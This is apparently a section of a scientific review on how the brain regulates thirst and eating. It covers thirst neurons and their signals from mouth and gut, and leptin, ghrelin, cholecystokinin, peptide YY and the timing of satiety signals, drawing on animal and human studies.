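Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, used fibre photometry to record from thirst-promoting neurons in the subfornical organ of mice. Injecting a strong salt solution quickly made the neurons more active. So did mannitol, a sugar alcohol, at an equivalent concentration, so the neurons respond to concentration in general rather than to sodium specifically. Injections that lowered blood volume or blood pressure also activated them, but more slowly. Drugs that block angiotensin, a hormone made when blood volume or pressure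 falls, abolished these slower responses but did not affect the response to salt. The neurons therefore sense concentration fairly directly but depend on angiotensin to detect changes in volume.

Stimulating the subfornical neurons makes even a sated mouse drink. In *Hierarchical neural architecture underlying thirst regulation*, Augustine, Gokce and colleagues (2018) found that this effect was much weaker after they killed certain excitatory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus. Stimulating those median preoptic neurons still made mice drink after the researchers killed the subfornical ones. So the subfornical organ seems to drive drinking largely through the median preoptic nucleus.

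### Sham drinking

Sham drinking uses the same surgical openings as sham feeding. Ryan writes that animals drink considerably more than their deficit when the water they swallow drains out, and that many continue until they seem tired. Drinking and swallowing are therefore not enough to end thirst.

Water put into the intestine during sham drinking reduces intake in proportion to the dose but does not stop it. Water infused into a vein also reduces sham drinking, though by less than expected if thirst depended only on the blood. Inflating a balloon in the stomach also inhibits drinking, as does filling the stomach with air or strong salt solution, neither of which relieves dehydration.

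The signals are hard to separate further by measuring only how much an animal drinks, because drinking and absorption both change over minutes. Recording from thirst neurons gives a faster measure.

### The drop at the first lick

Zimmerman and colleagues kept mice without water for 48 hours and then gave them access to a water bottle. The activity of the subfornical neurons began to fall at the first lick and was much lower within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when this activity reached its normal level. Blood samples taken five minutes after water became available showed no change in concentration or in plasma protein, which the researchers used as a measure of blood volume.

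The neurons did not respond when mice saw water they could not drink, encountered a cue previously paired with water, or licked an empty bottle several hundred times. Hunger neurons do respond before the mouse eats, which makes it puzzling that the mouse still eats once its drive has gone. Drinking does not pose this puzzle, because each gulp is rewarding if it lowers the drive a little.

The neurons' activity closely resembles the running count that the homeostatic model requires. Eating has the opposite effect to drinking. When fasted mice ate chow without water, the neurons' activity rose as soon as eating began and levelled off within 15 minutes. The blood had not become more concentrated by then, but it had by 45 minutes.

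To test whether the drop is enough to end drinking, Zimmerman and colleagues used light to silence the neurons in thirsty mice. The mice stopped drinking almost completely, then started again about two minutes after the light went off. They ate normally during silencing, so the light had not just made them inactive. The experiment doesn't prove that the natural drop is sufficient, because artificial silencing may reduce activity further than the natural drop, which only returns it to its usual level.

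But a drop in thirst neuron activity probably does affect behaviour faster than a drop in hunger neuron activity. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating the subfornical neurons for an hour had no effect on what mice consumed afterwards, unlike stimulating AgRP neurons in advance. If thirst neurons become quiet too soon, there seems to be no comparable after-effect to keep the animal drinking.

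### A signal from gulping

Part of the early drop in thirst neuron activity comes from inhibitory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus. Augustine and colleagues found that these inhibitory neurons became active while mice drank and returned to normal when the mice stopped. They directly inhibited all 16 subfornical thirst neurons that the researchers tested.

The inhibitory neurons responded equally to water and isotonic saline, which is salt water about as concentrated as blood. They also responded to silicone oil, which contains no water. But they did not respond when mice ate a gel that was 98% water, even though the mice got about as much water from it as from drinking.

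Augustine and colleagues suspected that the neurons detect the speed of swallowing, since animals can gulp liquid much faster than they can eat solids. They gave mice 30 seconds of access to water, either all at once or in 15 periods of two seconds. Continuous access produced a larger response, regardless of how much the mice drank. The signal is therefore a proxy for volume that works only because most liquids an animal gulps are mainly water.

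Silencing the inhibitory neurons had little effect on how much water thirsty mice drank in half an hour, but it made them drink much more isotonic saline. This suggests that water triggers a second mechanism that stops drinking, and that isotonic saline does not.

### The gut checks the concentration

In *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) looked for the second signal by infusing liquids through a tube into the stomach while recording from the subfornical neurons. Water lowered the neurons' activity after an average of 105 seconds, and strong salt water raised it. Across several salt concentrations, the change in activity was almost exactly proportional to the concentration of the infused liquid.

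The response was complete before blood concentration changed detectably. Mannitol, which mice do not absorb from the gut, also strongly activated the neurons. The researchers therefore concluded that the body senses concentration in the gut, probably in the upper small intestine, or in the blood vessels leading from the gut to the liver. Cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the response, though hormones may also contribute.

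Dajose's *How Gut Neurons Communicate With the Brain to Control Thirst* describes later work by Ichiki and colleagues that traced the response to water to vagal fibres around the portal vein. These fibres respond partly to a hormone that the gut releases after a drink and do not appear to sense concentration themselves, so even this check on the mouth's signal relies on another proxy.

Thirsty mice that received water through the tube hardly drank when later offered a bottle. They drank again if the researchers reactivated their subfornical neurons with light, so the infusion must normally stop drinking by quieting those neurons. An equal volume of isotonic saline did not have this effect, so stretching the stomach could not explain it. This result seems to conflict with the balloon experiments, but those used other species and may have stretched the stomach further.

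### What happens after salt water

Salt water is a good test because it is a liquid that worsens dehydration. In both of their studies, Zimmerman and colleagues offered mice 300 mM salt solution, which is about twice as concentrated as blood. The subfornical neurons at first responded as they did to water. After about a minute, their activity began to rise, and it returned to its earlier level after each bout of drinking.

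To show that the gut caused this rebound, the researchers put a small amount of concentrated salt solution into thirsty mice's stomachs and then let them drink plain water. The neurons became less active during each bout of drinking and recovered afterwards, as if the mice had drunk salt water. The same dose of salt injected into the abdomen did not cause a rebound.

| What the mouse received | Early change in thirst neurons | Later change |
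|---|---|---|
| Water to drink | Activity falls from the first lick | Stays low |
| Isotonic saline to drink | Falls during drinking | Recovers when drinking stops |
| Strong salt water to drink | Falls from the first lick | Recovers after each bout |
| Water through a stomach tube | None for about 105 seconds | Falls |
| Strong salt water through a stomach tube | None at first | Rises |
| Water to drink, with strong salt already in the stomach | Falls during drinking | Recovers after each bout |

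Signals from the gut correct the mouth's estimate quickly enough to limit the damage, but they do not identify which drink caused the error. When thirsty mice had one bottle of water and two of salt water, they initially drank from all three indiscriminately. Their guts soon became salty, and the activity of their thirst neurons then rebounded even after a drink from the water bottle. A mouse that learned from each rebound alone would sometimes wrongly attribute it to the water.

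Recordings from individual cells suggest that single neurons combine the signals. Many of the median preoptic neurons that became quiet when water entered the stomach were also active during thirst, and drinking rapidly quieted neurons that responded to salty blood. In the subfornical organ, signals from the gut and the blood appeared to add together.

The combined activity is still an imperfect measure of drive. Concentrated salt in the stomach activated the subfornical neurons whether or not a mouse was dehydrated, but it increased drinking only in dehydrated mice. Something else must also affect whether a mouse starts to drink.

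In the single-cell recordings, Zimmerman and colleagues also found that drinking activated 28% of the inhibitory median preoptic neurons but quieted 36%, so these neurons aren't a uniform set of gulp detectors. Augustine and colleagues had measured only the population's combined activity, which would hide this difference. The population can still restrain drinking, as the silencing experiment showed.

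### Vasopressin neurons look further ahead

The brain also releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality* that drinking suppresses vasopressin neurons and eating stimulates them, both before the blood's concentration changes.

Unlike the subfornical neurons, vasopressin neurons also respond to cues that predict water. Neuroscience News' *Neurons Anticipate Body's Response to Food and Water* (2016) describes recordings in which such cues reduced their activity within seconds. A false cue may be less dangerous when it affects the kidneys than when it quenches thirst, because an animal that never gets the water loses a little extra in its urine but remains motivated to find a drink.

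### Quenching without dopamine

If reward is a fall in drive, quieting thirst neurons should be rewarding however it happens. Augustine, Ebisu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals*, using a sensor that detects fast changes in dopamine. Drinking triggered dopamine release, but reducing the thirst drive by itself did not.

Keramati and Gutkin's model is consistent with part of this result, because it assigns no reward to water that bypasses the mouth. But that does not explain why the neurons that best resemble the model's drive can become quiet without producing its reward signal.

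However, dopamine may not be the only form of reward. Ryan notes that animals will work to relieve the unpleasantness of thirst, so the fall in thirst neuron activity could reinforce behaviour without a burst of dopamine. Dopamine may also respond later, when the water reaches the blood.

### Cold mouths and overdrinking runners

Cold is a false signal that the thirst system only partly corrects. Zimmerman and colleagues found in 2016 that cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced activity in the subfornical neurons of thirsty mice, while metal at room temperature did not. Each lick of water at 12°C also lowered activity more than a lick at 36°C. The mice drank until activity fell to about the same level at every temperature, so they needed fewer licks of cold water.

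This may be why sucking ice relieves thirst in people even though it supplies little water. Temperature did not affect the inhibitory neurons that respond to gulping, so the cold signal probably reaches the thirst neurons by another route.

A false signal in the mouth may relieve thirst only briefly. Ryan cites a study in which gargling water reduced thirst in dehydrated people for about 15 minutes. That is long enough to delay a drink, and someone could repeat the gargling.

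Overdrinking during exercise has a different explanation. Christopher Almond and colleagues (2005), in *Hyponatremia among Runners in the Boston Marathon*, took blood from 488 runners at the finish and found that 13% had low blood sodium. This was more common among runners who gained weight during the race, which suggests they drank more than they lost.

A false sensor reading can't easily explain why the runners drank too much, because plain water quiets thirst through both the mouth and the gut. Ryan reports that drinking becomes unpleasant when people drink more than they need. The runners were probably following advice or a schedule rather than their thirst. Exercise can also raise vasopressin even when the blood is already dilute, which prevents the kidneys from removing the excess water.

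### How long does the mouth signal last?

Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) proposed that the signal from the mouth is brief, and that the gut then either prolongs the drop in thirst-neuron activity or reverses it. A preprint from the same laboratory, *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (1 October 2026), challenges the claim that the signal is brief. Liu, Namkung and colleagues recorded from thirst neurons during sham drinking. The neurons' activity fell in proportion to how much the animals drank and stayed low for tens of minutes after drinking stopped, although the animals had absorbed none of the water.

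The earlier salt-water tests could not show whether the mouth signal had worn off, because salt in the gut raises the neurons' activity and could itself have caused the rebound. The isotonic saline result is harder to explain, because this saline has little effect through the gut, yet the neurons recovered soon after mice stopped drinking it.

Perhaps the mouth provides two signals, a brief one for any gulped liquid and a lasting one for water. Liu and colleagues found that the lasting effect required water to pass through the mouth, and that licking or swallowing alone did not produce it. Recording thirst neurons during sham drinking of water, isotonic saline and silicone oil would help test this idea. If it is right, only water should keep the neurons quiet after drinking stops.

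How the mouth recognises water is also uncertain. Ryan describes taste cells that detect water through their sensitivity to acid. But when researchers activated these cells with light, thirsty mice kept licking an empty bottle. The taste of water therefore seems to encourage drinking without quenching thirst by itself.

According to Liu and colleagues, the lasting effect is learned. It weakened with repeated sham drinking, and experiments with strong salt water showed that the learning can work in both directions. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports the same weakening in rats' median preoptic neurons. Knight's laboratory is at that university, so this may not be an independent replication.

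Learning could reconcile the new results with the older experiments, in which sham-drinking animals drank far beyond their deficit. An animal new to the procedure would still have a strong mouth signal from a lifetime of ordinary drinking. With practice, the signal would weaken and the animal would drink more, as rats eat more with repeated sham feeding. An animal should drink more of a liquid that hydrates poorly, but doing so cannot help when the water drains away.

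## Leptin, ghrelin and cholecystokinin as reports of stores and meals

Signals from the mouth and gut track a drink or meal in progress, but they do not show how much fat the body has stored. The brain tracks fat stores largely through leptin, which fat cells release into the blood. Two other hormones relate to single meals. The stomach releases ghrelin, which increases hunger, when it has been empty for some time, and the small intestine releases cholecystokinin (CCK) when food arrives. Each of these hormones can change without a matching change in the body's state.

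### Leptin as a measure of fat

Leptin acts on several groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. It excites the POMC neurons of the arcuate nucleus, which reduce eating, and it quiets AgRP neurons, partly through other cells that inhibit them.

*Serum immunoreactive-leptin concentrations in normal-weight and obese humans* (1996) reports measurements from 275 people. Leptin concentration correlated with body fat percentage (r = 0.85), which accounted for about 72% of the variation in leptin between people. The average concentration was 31.3 ng/ml in obese people and 7.5 ng/ml in people of normal weight.

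Other studies found a weaker correlation between leptin and body fat. Ostlund, Yang and colleagues, in *Relation between plasma leptin concentration and body fat, gender, diet, age*, report a correlation of 0.71 in 204 adults. Women had three times as much leptin as men, and people over 60 had about half as much as younger adults. *Gender Dimorphism in Skeletal Muscle Leptin Receptors, Serum Leptin and Insulin Sensitivity* reports that a difference between the sexes remains after adjusting for women's greater body fat. Where the fat is may also matter. *Leveraging Multiomic Signatures to Predict Body Composition* notes that the leptin gene is two to three times as active in fat under the skin as in fat around the organs.

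These differences between people probably do little harm, because each brain only has to interpret the leptin from its own body. It matters more when a person's leptin level changes but their body fat does not.

### Fasting lowers leptin much faster than fat

In *Effect of fasting, refeeding, and dietary fat restriction on plasma leptin levels* (1997), seven nonobese women fasted for three days. They lost 2.6% of their weight, but their leptin fell by 61.9%. Nine obese men lost 21.4% of their weight, and their leptin fell by 76.3%. For each per cent of weight lost, leptin fell nearly seven times as much in the women as in the men, although the groups are too different for an exact comparison. The women's leptin returned to its starting level within 12 hours of eating again, too soon for them to have replaced the lost fat.

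Single meals had no effect on leptin, and neither did seven weeks on a low-fat diet. *Responses of leptin to short-term fasting and refeeding in humans* (1996) found that infusing a small amount of glucose during a fast prevented the fall in leptin. Leptin therefore seems to reflect both the size of the fat stores and whether the body has to draw on them heavily.

Leptin also falls during a diet by more than the loss of fat explains. In seven obese people who lost weight, it fell and then rose again while they held the lower weight. It should still stay below its original level afterwards, and that part of the fall accurately reflects the person's smaller fat stores.

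### A blocked receiver

Obese people don't eat less until they are lean again, as they would if leptin simply tracked body fat and the brain responded in proportion. Giving them more leptin barely helps. *Recent progress on action and regulation of anorexigenic adipokine leptin* explains that leptin treatment greatly reduces weight in people who have little of the hormone, such as those with an inherited deficiency, but hardly affects people who already have a lot. Researchers call this weak response leptin resistance, and they disagree about what causes it.

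One explanation is that something inside the neurons blocks leptin's effect. In *A cellular and molecular basis of leptin resistance*, Tan, Hedbacker and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving obese mice rapamycin, which inhibits the enzyme mTOR. They suspected mTOR because leptin injections lowered levels of two amino acids that activate it, but only in mice that responded to leptin. Over ten weeks, the treated mice ate 149 grams of food and lost 27.6% of their weight, while untreated mice ate 187 grams and gained 3.7%.

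If rapamycin works by restoring leptin's effect, it should not reduce eating in mice that lack leptin or its receptor. On rapamycin, these mice ate as much as before, and the modest weight they lost was mainly lean tissue. Tan and colleagues also found that leptin injections led to weight loss in obese mice that had taken rapamycin for three weeks, but not in untreated obese mice.

Weight loss alone might restore the response to leptin, so the researchers gave another group only as much food as the rapamycin mice ate. This group still did not respond. But it had 41.5 ng/ml of leptin in its blood, compared with 19.1 ng/ml in the rapamycin mice, so the comparison cannot separate the drug's effect from that of lower leptin. The genetic experiments are more convincing. Increasing mTOR activity only in POMC neurons caused leptin resistance, and disabling activators of mTOR in those neurons reduced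 weight gain on a high-fat diet.

Rapamycin itself is a poor candidate for treating obesity. It worsened blood glucose control in the mice, and *Restoring leptin sensitivity in metabolic and extra-metabolic leptin resistance* adds that in people it suppresses the immune system and disturbs blood fat levels.

Leptin resistance may also involve neurons that have no leptin receptor. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *An alternative neural basis underlying leptin resistance*, studied such neurons in the arcuate nucleus. Palatable food made them more active, and long-term inhibition of them reduced obesity. *Central leptin pathways in metabolic homeostasis* reports that activating these neurons causes obesity even when leptin signalling is intact. In that case the brain would receive leptin's signal normally, but other signals would outweigh it.

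### An effect of high leptin itself

Dell'Orco, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Increased leptin signaling drives the response of hypothalamic LepRb neurons*, measured which genes were active in hypothalamic cells with leptin receptors. The pattern in obese mice resembled the pattern in lean mice given extra leptin. If obesity blocked leptin signaling in these cells, the pattern should instead have resembled that of a leptin shortage. However, the researchers pooled cells from the whole hypothalamus, so they could have missed a block confined to POMC neurons.

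Belmont-Rausch, Kapel and colleagues (2026), in *Leptin-sensitive hypothalamic Lepr+/Glp1r+ neurons limit hyperphagia and weight gain in diet-induced obesity*, measured leptin signalling separately in different cell types. A chemical marker of this signalling rose only slightly in the AgRP and POMC neurons of obese mice, but in one group of neurons that inhibit AgRP cells, the share of cells with the marker rose from 0.33% to 21.1%. This comparison used only three mice per diet, though a separate measure of gene activity in more animals gave similar results. No cell type showed less leptin signalling in obese mice than in lean ones, but most had stopped responding to further increases in leptin.

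The responsive cells also limit overeating. When normal mice switch to fatty food, they overeat for a few days and return to their usual intake within about a week. Mice without leptin receptors in these cells went on overeating and gained more weight. So high leptin still limits eating in obesity, at least in mice.

High leptin may itself cause leptin resistance. Dell'Orco and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that cannot make the hormone. A pump supplied them with a normal, constant amount, which made them lean. On a rich diet they still became obese, but they remained sensitive to extra doses because their leptin could not rise. They therefore did not need to be resistant to become obese. Conversely, artificially high leptin can make mice insensitive to further leptin.

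This explanation predicts that lowering leptin could help obese mice. In *Partial Leptin Reduction as an Insulin Sensitization and Weight Loss Strategy*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) lowered it with a neutralising antibody. The mice ate less, and their hypothalamic neurons became sensitive to leptin again. In *Partial leptin deficiency confers resistance to diet-induced obesity in mice*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) found that mice with a partial deficiency gained less weight on a fatty diet, although an earlier study had suggested the opposite.

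These results are hard to reconcile with those of Belmont-Rausch and colleagues, whose mice ate more when leptin could no longer act on one group of cells. The size of the reduction may explain the difference. Removing a receptor abolishes the signal in those cells, whereas the antibody left some leptin in the blood, and the other cells may have responded better to this smaller amount. Nobody has yet shown at what level a reduction stops helping and starts to increase hunger.

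### A signal that works best for scarcity

Leptin may have evolved mainly to signal that food is short. It falls too quickly during a fast to be a good measure of fat, but the fall is a useful early warning because an animal that responded only once its fat was low would be too late. Chan, Heist and colleagues (2003), in *The role of falling leptin levels in the neuroendocrine and metabolic adaptation*, had lean men fast for 72 hours on three occasions, with a placebo, a low dose of leptin or enough leptin to keep the level normal. Keeping leptin normal prevented the fall in reproductive hormones that fasting usually causes. The men were just as short of food as on the placebo, so the usual hormonal fall is a response to falling leptin.

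Gene measurements also suggest that the brain's response to excess leptin is not the reverse of its response to a shortage. Restoring normal leptin in mice that lacked it changed gene activity quite differently from raising leptin above normal in healthy mice.

Leptin cannot be purely a scarcity signal. Lean mice given extra leptin by pump for about ten days lost 2.8 grams, while mice given salt water gained 0.7. The response to rising leptin seems to weaken gradually rather than stop at the normal level.

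A sensor that under-reads surplus could cause severe overeating in the homeostatic learning model. With squared drive, a mouthful worth 1 unit raises drive by $2s + 1$ when the animal is already $s$ units above its setpoint. An agent with a palatability bonus of 6 would stop at a surplus of 3, where the next mouthful would raise drive by 7. Suppose its sensor cannot read a surplus above 2. Past that point, every mouthful appears to raise drive by only 5, which is less than the bonus, so the agent never stops. Real mice eventually level off, even those without leptin receptors in the responsive cells, so something else must limit their surplus.

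The scarcity account and the high-leptin account complement each other. A system that responds weakly to surplus would let an animal gain weight on rich food, and the resulting high leptin would then weaken the response to further increases. The block that Tan and colleagues found in POMC neurons could contribute to this weakening. It is less plausible as the original cause of obesity, because mice with constant leptin levels became obese while still sensitive to leptin.

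### Ghrelin follows the clock as well as the stomach

Ghrelin acts on AgRP neurons, among other targets, and its level rises during a fast. David Cummings and colleagues found in 2001 that ghrelin in people's blood also nearly doubled just before each meal and fell to its lowest point within an hour of eating. Their volunteers ate at fixed times, so the rise could have reflected either an empty stomach or the approach of a familiar mealtime.

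Experiments on rats suggest that mealtimes affect when ghrelin rises. When Drazen and colleagues (2006) fed rats only during the same few hours each day, ghrelin peaked shortly before the food was due. In rats that could eat at any time, it peaked around the start of the night, when rats normally eat most. Ghrelin is therefore partly a prediction based on past meals. Someone who has changed their mealtimes could feel hungry at their old lunch hour even if they need food no more than they did an hour earlier.

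Wren and colleagues (2001) infused ghrelin into nine healthy volunteers, who ate 28% more at a buffet than they did after a saline infusion. But Sun, Ahmed and Smith (2003) reported that mice lacking the ghrelin gene grew and ate normally. Those mice might have compensated during development, so another group destroyed most of the ghrelin-producing cells in adult mice. These mice also continued to eat normal amounts.

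Infusing ghrelin shows its effects when it is abundant, but finding out which functions depend on it requires deleting it. Falling leptin, an empty gut and habit still prompt an animal without ghrelin to eat. Ghrelin may matter more in severe food shortage. Mice that cannot make its active form develop dangerously low blood sugar when fed only 40% of their usual food for several days, because they release too little growth hormone.

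The brain's response to ghrelin also depends on leptin. In experiments by Belmont-Rausch and colleagues, a ghrelin injection did not make ordinary obese mice eat more, but it did increase eating in obese mice whose AgRP-inhibiting cells had lost their leptin receptors. Plentiful fat can thus cancel the effect of a hunger signal from the stomach.

In everyday conditions, ghrelin levels are a poor predictor of how much a person is about to eat. *The effects of exercise and ambient temperature on dietary intake* compared hormone levels in more than 500 blood samples with the energy people consumed in the next half hour. The correlation for active ghrelin was 0.08. Leptin's correlation with intake was 0.04, but its correlation with body fat was 0.75, as expected of a hormone that reflects fat stores and not meals.

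### Cholecystokinin and the end of a meal

Forsyth notes that fat and amino acids are especially effective at making the upper intestine release CCK. In *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation* (2014), Smith and Gibbs recall that they began studying CCK in 1972 because their animals reliably stopped eating within 30 minutes, and they doubted that stretching of the stomach could be the only cause.

Gibbs, Young and Smith (1973) used 120 rats in *Cholecystokinin decreases food intake in rats*. They injected a CCK extract into the abdomens of fasted rats just before a meal, and the rats ate less at higher doses. The extract was only about 20% pure, but a synthetic eight-amino-acid fragment of CCK, the octapeptide, reduced eating by the same amount.

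The same three researchers then tried CCK in sham-feeding rats. Untreated rats kept eating throughout a two-hour test, but rats that received CCK beforehand stopped, groomed and went to sleep, as they would after a real meal. The hormone is potent in monkeys too. Gibbs, Falasco and McHugh (1976), in *Cholecystokinin-decreased food intake in rhesus monkeys*, gave it into a vein, and the lowest dose, 5 units per kilogram of body weight, reduced a meal of solid food by 26%. (These units measure how strongly an extract makes the gall bladder contract.)

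A real meal produces satiation, which ends eating, and satiety, which delays the next meal. Kraly and colleagues tested both effects in 1978. Rats given 30 units of CCK extract per kilogram ate sham meals about as large as normal meals and waited about as long as normal before eating again. The synthetic octapeptide, a fragment of the hormone, did not reproduce the normal wait. The full hormone may last longer in the body than the fragment, or another intestinal substance in the extract may have delayed the next meal. The evidence that CCK produces satiation is therefore much better than the evidence that it produces satiety.

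### Full or sick?

A rat that feels sick also stops eating, so a drop in intake after an injection does not show that the injection made the rat feel full. Researchers check for sickness with a taste-aversion test. They let a rat drink something with an unfamiliar taste, such as saccharin, and then inject the substance. If the substance makes the rat ill, the rat will later avoid that taste, even after a single pairing.

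According to Smith and Gibbs, doses of CCK that reduced eating did not make rats avoid saccharin. The rats did not look ill, and they drank normally after going without water, so the hormone had not suppressed behaviour in general. These results do not rule out nausea, because mild nausea might reduce eating without creating a taste aversion. In 1977 Deutsch and Hardy reported that CCK did make rats avoid a taste paired with it.

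Experiments that do not inject CCK provide better evidence. In *Blockade of type A, but not type B, CCK receptors postpones satiety*, Moran, Ameglio and colleagues (1993) gave monkeys a drug that blocks one type of CCK receptor, and the monkeys became satiated later. This delay would be expected if the CCK that the body releases during a meal normally helps to end it, and sickness from an injected dose cannot explain it.

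CCK travels in the blood, but its effect on eating depends largely on the vagus nerve. Smith, Jerome and colleagues (1981), in *Abdominal vagotomy blocks the satiety effect of cholecystokinin in the rat*, injected rats with 1 to 8 micrograms of CCK octapeptide per kilogram. Cutting the vagus nerve in the abdomen, or just its branches to the stomach, weakened or abolished the effect, while damaging part of the hypothalamus did not.

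CCK signals that certain nutrients have reached the intestine, but it does not measure how much energy the body will get. Smith and Gibbs describe an experiment in which monkeys received the amino acid phenylalanine in the stomach before a meal. The natural form, which releases CCK, made them take in fewer calories over the next three hours, apparently because their bodies responded to it as if it were part of the meal. An equal volume of its mirror-image form, which does not release CCK, had no such effect.

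CCK also wears off quickly, and rats that receive it at every meal make up for smaller meals by eating more often. In early studies in people, a rapid injection reduced eating, but a slow infusion at a dose meant to match normal digestion increased it.

### Peptide YY

Peptide YY comes mainly from cells further down the gut and acts partly on the arcuate nucleus. Its level rises after a meal and stays up for hours, so it can affect when the next meal starts as well as when the current one ends. In 2003 Batterham and colleagues infused one form of it into lean and obese people, and both groups ate about 30% less at a buffet two hours later. Obese people thus responded to peptide YY even though they hardly respond to leptin. However, several laboratories could not reproduce its effect on eating in rodents. Natural differences in the hormone also predict intake only weakly. In *The effects of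 exercise and ambient temperature on dietary intake*, peptide YY correlated at −0.25 with the energy people ate in the next half hour, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

| Hormone | Quantity it mainly reports | Delay | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin | Stored fat | No response to a single meal; falls over days of fasting and recovers within 12 hours of refeeding | Falls much faster than fat in a fast; further increases have little effect in obesity |
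| Ghrelin | Time without food and the approach of a usual mealtime | Rises before a meal and falls within about an hour of eating | Follows the schedule even when need has not changed |
| Cholecystokinin | Fat and amino acids in the upper intestine | Minutes | Signals that nutrients have arrived, not how much energy they contain |
| Peptide YY | Food further along the gut | Rises after a meal and lasts for hours | Only weakly related to how much a person eats next |

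## Several satiety signals on different timescales

Taste, stomach stretch, and gut and fat hormones can each give the brain wrong information, but usually at different times and for different reasons. An animal that uses all of these signals may therefore regulate itself better than it could with any one alone. When experimenters fake a single signal, the animal often changes its pattern of eating but still eats about the same amount over several days. This protection is weaker when one fault affects several signals, or when the signal that should correct the others has little effect.

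### From seconds to weeks

*Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* describes the usual order of these signals, the "satiety cascade" of Blundell and colleagues. The cascade runs from taste and expectation through the stomach and intestine to the fuels the body absorbs. Fat stores extend the sequence to days and weeks.

| Signal | Delay | What it measures | What can mislead it |
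|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, smell and swallowing | Seconds | Sensed properties and amount of food | Sweeteners, sham feeding |
| Stomach stretch | Minutes | Volume in the stomach | A balloon, bulky food with little energy |
| Nutrients in the intestine | Minutes to an hour | Certain molecules at the gut wall | MDG, injected cholecystokinin (CCK) |
| Absorbed fuels | Hours | Glucose and other fuels in the blood | Injected glucose |
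| Fat stores | Days or longer | Leptin in the blood | A short fast |

The stages overlap, because food is already in the intestine when a monkey finishes its meal. According to *The Gut–Brain Axis and Its Role in Controlling Eating Behavior*, CCK rises over the 10 to 30 minutes after eating, but its half-life in the blood is only one or two minutes. CCK therefore stays high only while the intestine keeps releasing it.

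Maniscalco, Kreisler and Rinaman (2013), in *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia*, note that rats still end their meals after the brainstem is surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain. In an intact animal, hormones and signals from the forebrain change how strongly a given amount of fullness restrains eating. A slow signal can therefore correct a fast one by strengthening or weakening its effect at the next meal.

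### Volume in the stomach, nutrients in the intestine

Salt water and liquid food stretch the stomach equally, so comparing them shows whether the stomach also detects nutrients. Experimenters fitted rats with a cuff that closed the pylorus, the stomach's outlet, and then infused one of the liquids into the stomach. *Review on the Regional Effects of Gastrointestinal Luminal Stimulation on Appetite* (Wilbrink, Masclee and colleagues, 2021) reports that both liquids reduced eating by a similar amount, so the nutrients had no additional effect while they stayed in the stomach.

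The intestine responds to nutrients in people as well as in monkeys. In the human experiments that Wilbrink and colleagues reviewed, mostly on healthy young men, researchers infused food through a tube and measured how much people ate. Fat entering the duodenum at up to 1.5 kcal a minute reduced intake by only 3% on average, while 2 to 4.9 kcal a minute reduced it by 21%. In the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, about 0.5 kcal a minute was enough for an 18% reduction. The ileum may be more sensitive because fat normally reaches it only when the upper intestine has not absorbed it all, which suggests a large meal.

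Glucose in the duodenum also reduced intake more than the same amount in a vein, so the rise in blood glucose cannot explain the whole effect.

Because the stomach senses volume, its signals can underestimate the energy in energy-dense food. *Are gastrointestinal signals the principal guides to human appetite and energy balance?* describes an 11-week study of volunteers whose meals differed only in energy density, with either 20–25% or 30–35% fat. Both groups ate about 1,400 to 1,450 grams of food a day, but their body weights diverged. Signals from the intestine and fat stores should have registered the extra energy, but they did not make people eat less. A small daily surplus may be hard to detect when meals vary anyway.

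### Smaller meals, but more of them

Injected CCK imitates the intestinal signal without the nutrients. In *Cholecystokinin persistently suppresses meal size but not food intake in free-feeding rats* (1984), West, Fey and Woods used a computer to monitor rats' eating and start a pump at the beginning of each meal. For four days the pump delivered salt water into the abdomen, which had no effect on eating. For the next six days it delivered 1.1 micrograms of a synthetic CCK fragment at every meal.

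Meals shrank by at least 44% and stayed small, but the rats ate more often. By the fourth day of CCK, their daily intake was back to normal. According to the abstract, the number of meals increased "by 162%", but this almost certainly means it increased *to* 162% of the earlier number. With meals at 56% of normal size, eating 2.62 times as often would raise intake by 47%, while eating 1.62 times as often would bring it to 91% of normal, much closer to what the rats ate.

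West, Greenwood and colleagues (1987), in *Infusion of cholecystokinin between meals into free-feeding rats*, tried to block this compensation. Seven rats received CCK near the end of each meal and more of it between meals, in increasing doses. The extra infusions at first kept the rats from eating more often. By the sixth and final day, their total intake had recovered, although their meals were still 29.9% smaller than before. Tolerance to CCK, which develops rapidly according to *Gut-Brain Endocrine Axes in Weight Regulation and Obesity Pharmacotherapy*, cannot explain this recovery, because CCK was still shrinking the rats' meals.

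Part of the compensation may not require any measure of energy, because a smaller meal leaves the gut sooner. McGrath, Spreckley and colleagues (2019), in *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic agents*, modelled rat feeding on this basis. In the model, the gut fills during eating and empties between bouts at a rate proportional to the square root of its contents. A fuller rat is more likely to end its meal and tends to wait longer before the next one. When the researchers made simulated rats eat more slowly and stop at a higher level of fullness, both the meals and the gaps between them grew, so intake over 24 hours hardly changed. The same mechanism should make rats given CCK eat small meals with short gaps between them.

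Faster emptying should help from the first day, but West's rats did not recover fully until the fourth. A slower signal of lost energy probably accounted for the rest of the recovery. In McGrath and colleagues' model, keeping food away for 45 minutes after each meal reduced intake as much as a high dose of peptide YY, because it limited how much the rats could compensate with extra meals. Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 can keep weight down for long periods, so compensation is not inevitable in practice either.

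### Taking a signal away

Removing a satiety signal has less consistent effects than adding a false one. When Moran and colleagues blocked one type of CCK receptor in monkeys, the monkeys ate up to 47% more over four hours, mainly because their first meal was larger and longer. Four hours is too short to show whether they would have compensated by eating less later. Rats that lack this receptor overeat and become obese, so other signals do not fully replace it. But *The Gut–Brain Axis and Its Role in Controlling Eating Behavior* attributes their obesity to excess neuropeptide Y, which acts in the brain to increase eating, so the loss of the gut signal may not be the main cause.

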